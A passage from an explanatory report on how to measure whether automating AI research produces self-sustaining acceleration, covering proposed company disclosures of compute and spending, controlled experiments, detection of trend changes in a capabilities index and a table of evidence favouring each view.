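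Ho and Whitfill also want to know whether methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones. If they usually do, researchers can make progress with small experiments. Testing this at the largest scale takes as much compute as training a frontier model, so only a few companies could do it. Ho and Whitfill accept that experiments will not resolve every disagreement and that researchers might still interpret the results with the wrong model.

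One reader of the article on the Effective Altruism Forum doubted that such experiments would add much to existing machine-learning research, and suggested studying the barriers to automating real research instead, such as how well AI learns from few examples or keeps learning on the job. Those studies would help predict when full automation might arrive, but not how much faster research would then go.

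#### Algorithms, data and inputs

To improve estimates of algorithmic progress, Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to disclose the training compute of models released after 2024, ideally with efficiency estimates for training runs of different sizes. Those estimates would show how much algorithmic improvements help when compute stays fixed, and the software loop depends on such gains. Chan and colleagues would also measure how efficiently models run, because that determines how many automated researchers a company can run.

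Companies could also test how much of the historical return to research is really due to better data. Ho and Whitfill propose controlled experiments that train models with old and new algorithms on old and new data.

The estimate of that return also depends on inputs that nobody has counted well. Ho and Whitfill point out that OpenAI benefits from academic research, which grows more slowly than the company's budget. Counting it would lower the measured growth of research effort and raise the estimated return. Better accounts from the companies alone would not solve this, because they would not cover academic research.

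The most useful missing figure from within the companies is the share of research spending that goes to running AI systems that do research. Cunningham and colleagues ask for separate figures for staff, experiments and research labour done by AI, along with total spending and the prices of these inputs. These figures would improve estimates of the return to research and of the value of better models. Cunningham and colleagues also want evidence on the share of technical advances that AI produces.

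Chan and colleagues consider spending data fairly easy to collect, since companies already track it for budgets and taxes. Of their 14 proposed measures, three are especially relevant here, but each can change for reasons other than automation:

- The share of compute used for internal AI work, compared with the share used to serve customers, should rise as AI takes over research. It could also fall because models have become cheaper to run.
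- Compute's share of research spending should rise if AI replaces people, but larger training runs or higher chip prices raise it too.
- The number of researchers should eventually fall, but it may first rise, because AI makes the remaining human work more valuable.

Some of this information is commercially sensitive, so Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report it confidentially to governments, which could publish totals for the whole industry. Independent checks would help, since a company that fears regulation might understate how much of its research it has automated. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed verified disclosure of how companies allocate their compute as a tool for AI governance.

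Anthropic and OpenAI have started to report figures on staff productivity and on AI's role in development, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026). OpenAI's figures also cover how fast it runs experiments and how often people have to step in during tasks of different lengths. Neither company has said what values would lead it to limit automation. A gain of 1 is a natural threshold, at least for the strength of the loop.

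#### Revenue and investment

Cunningham and colleagues request data on the cost of raising money, which would be most informative about the money loop after a model's performance surprises investors. If a model turns out much better than they expected and the company can then raise more money on better terms, the improvement probably caused the change. A steady rise in both capability and investment is much weaker evidence that better models attract more money.

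Revenue growth is also hard to attribute to a better model alone, because companies often release one together with lower prices, new products or more capacity to serve customers. Comparing how much similar customers buy of the old and new models at the same price would separate some of these effects.

#### The overall trend

Even without better data from companies, a large acceleration should show up in the ECI. Ho and colleagues tested this with simulated benchmark results in which the pace of progress suddenly doubled. With a realistic amount of noise, their method detected the change within two to three months.

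The method also raised false alarms in 38 per cent of simulations without any acceleration. If there were a 10 per cent chance that progress had doubled in speed, and the method never missed a real doubling, an alarm would be right only about 23 per cent of the time. Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate further.

The method also cannot identify the cause of an acceleration. On real data, it found that progress became 1.95 times as fast around April 2024. That was before AI did much of the companies' research, and several months before the first reasoning models came out, so the cause is unclear.

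Slower growth in outside inputs would be a more revealing test. Below the threshold, halving the growth of chips and staff eventually halves the growth of AI capability, whatever the loop gain, though a stronger loop delays the slowdown. If progress kept its pace for years after growth in outside inputs had slowed sharply, that would be strong evidence of self-sustaining feedback.

The table lists results that would favour one view or another.

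| Observation | What it would favour | Main alternative explanations |
|---|---|---|
| New models repeatedly raise total research effort by more than 15% per ECI point | A self-sustaining software loop, if the return to research is at least 1 | Easy tasks, or better tools around the models |
| The increase stays below 9% per point over several generations | A software loop that amplifies progress but cannot sustain acceleration | Researchers have not yet learned to use the new models well |
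| Ten times the AI labour on the same chips gives about three times the research effort | A strong loop after full automation | Results from small models may not apply to large ones |
| Ten times the AI labour gives less than twice the research effort | A loop that depends on more compute | Companies have not yet reorganised research around AI |
| Algorithms improve faster while staff and compute grow at their usual rates | A stronger software loop | New data, a new technique, or copying from competitors |
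| Unexpectedly good models quickly attract more revenue and investment | A strong money loop | Lower prices, more capacity, or general enthusiasm for AI |
| Progress keeps its pace for years after compute growth slows | Self-sustaining acceleration | Companies use existing compute better, or move it from customers to research |

Changes in compute can distort most of these observations. If a company doubles its compute while it adopts a better AI researcher, its progress will speed up even if the AI adds nothing. Analysts can correct for this only if they know how much compute went to training, experiments and AI labour.

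OpenAI's training pauses in 2026 can also distort the ECI. A pause delays the next model, but researchers may keep finding improvements, so one release can contain several months of discoveries. The ECI would then seem to stall and then jump, even if the pace of research had not changed. Measuring algorithmic efficiency by the date of each discovery instead of each model's release would remove much of this distortion, but only the companies have records of when discoveries were made.
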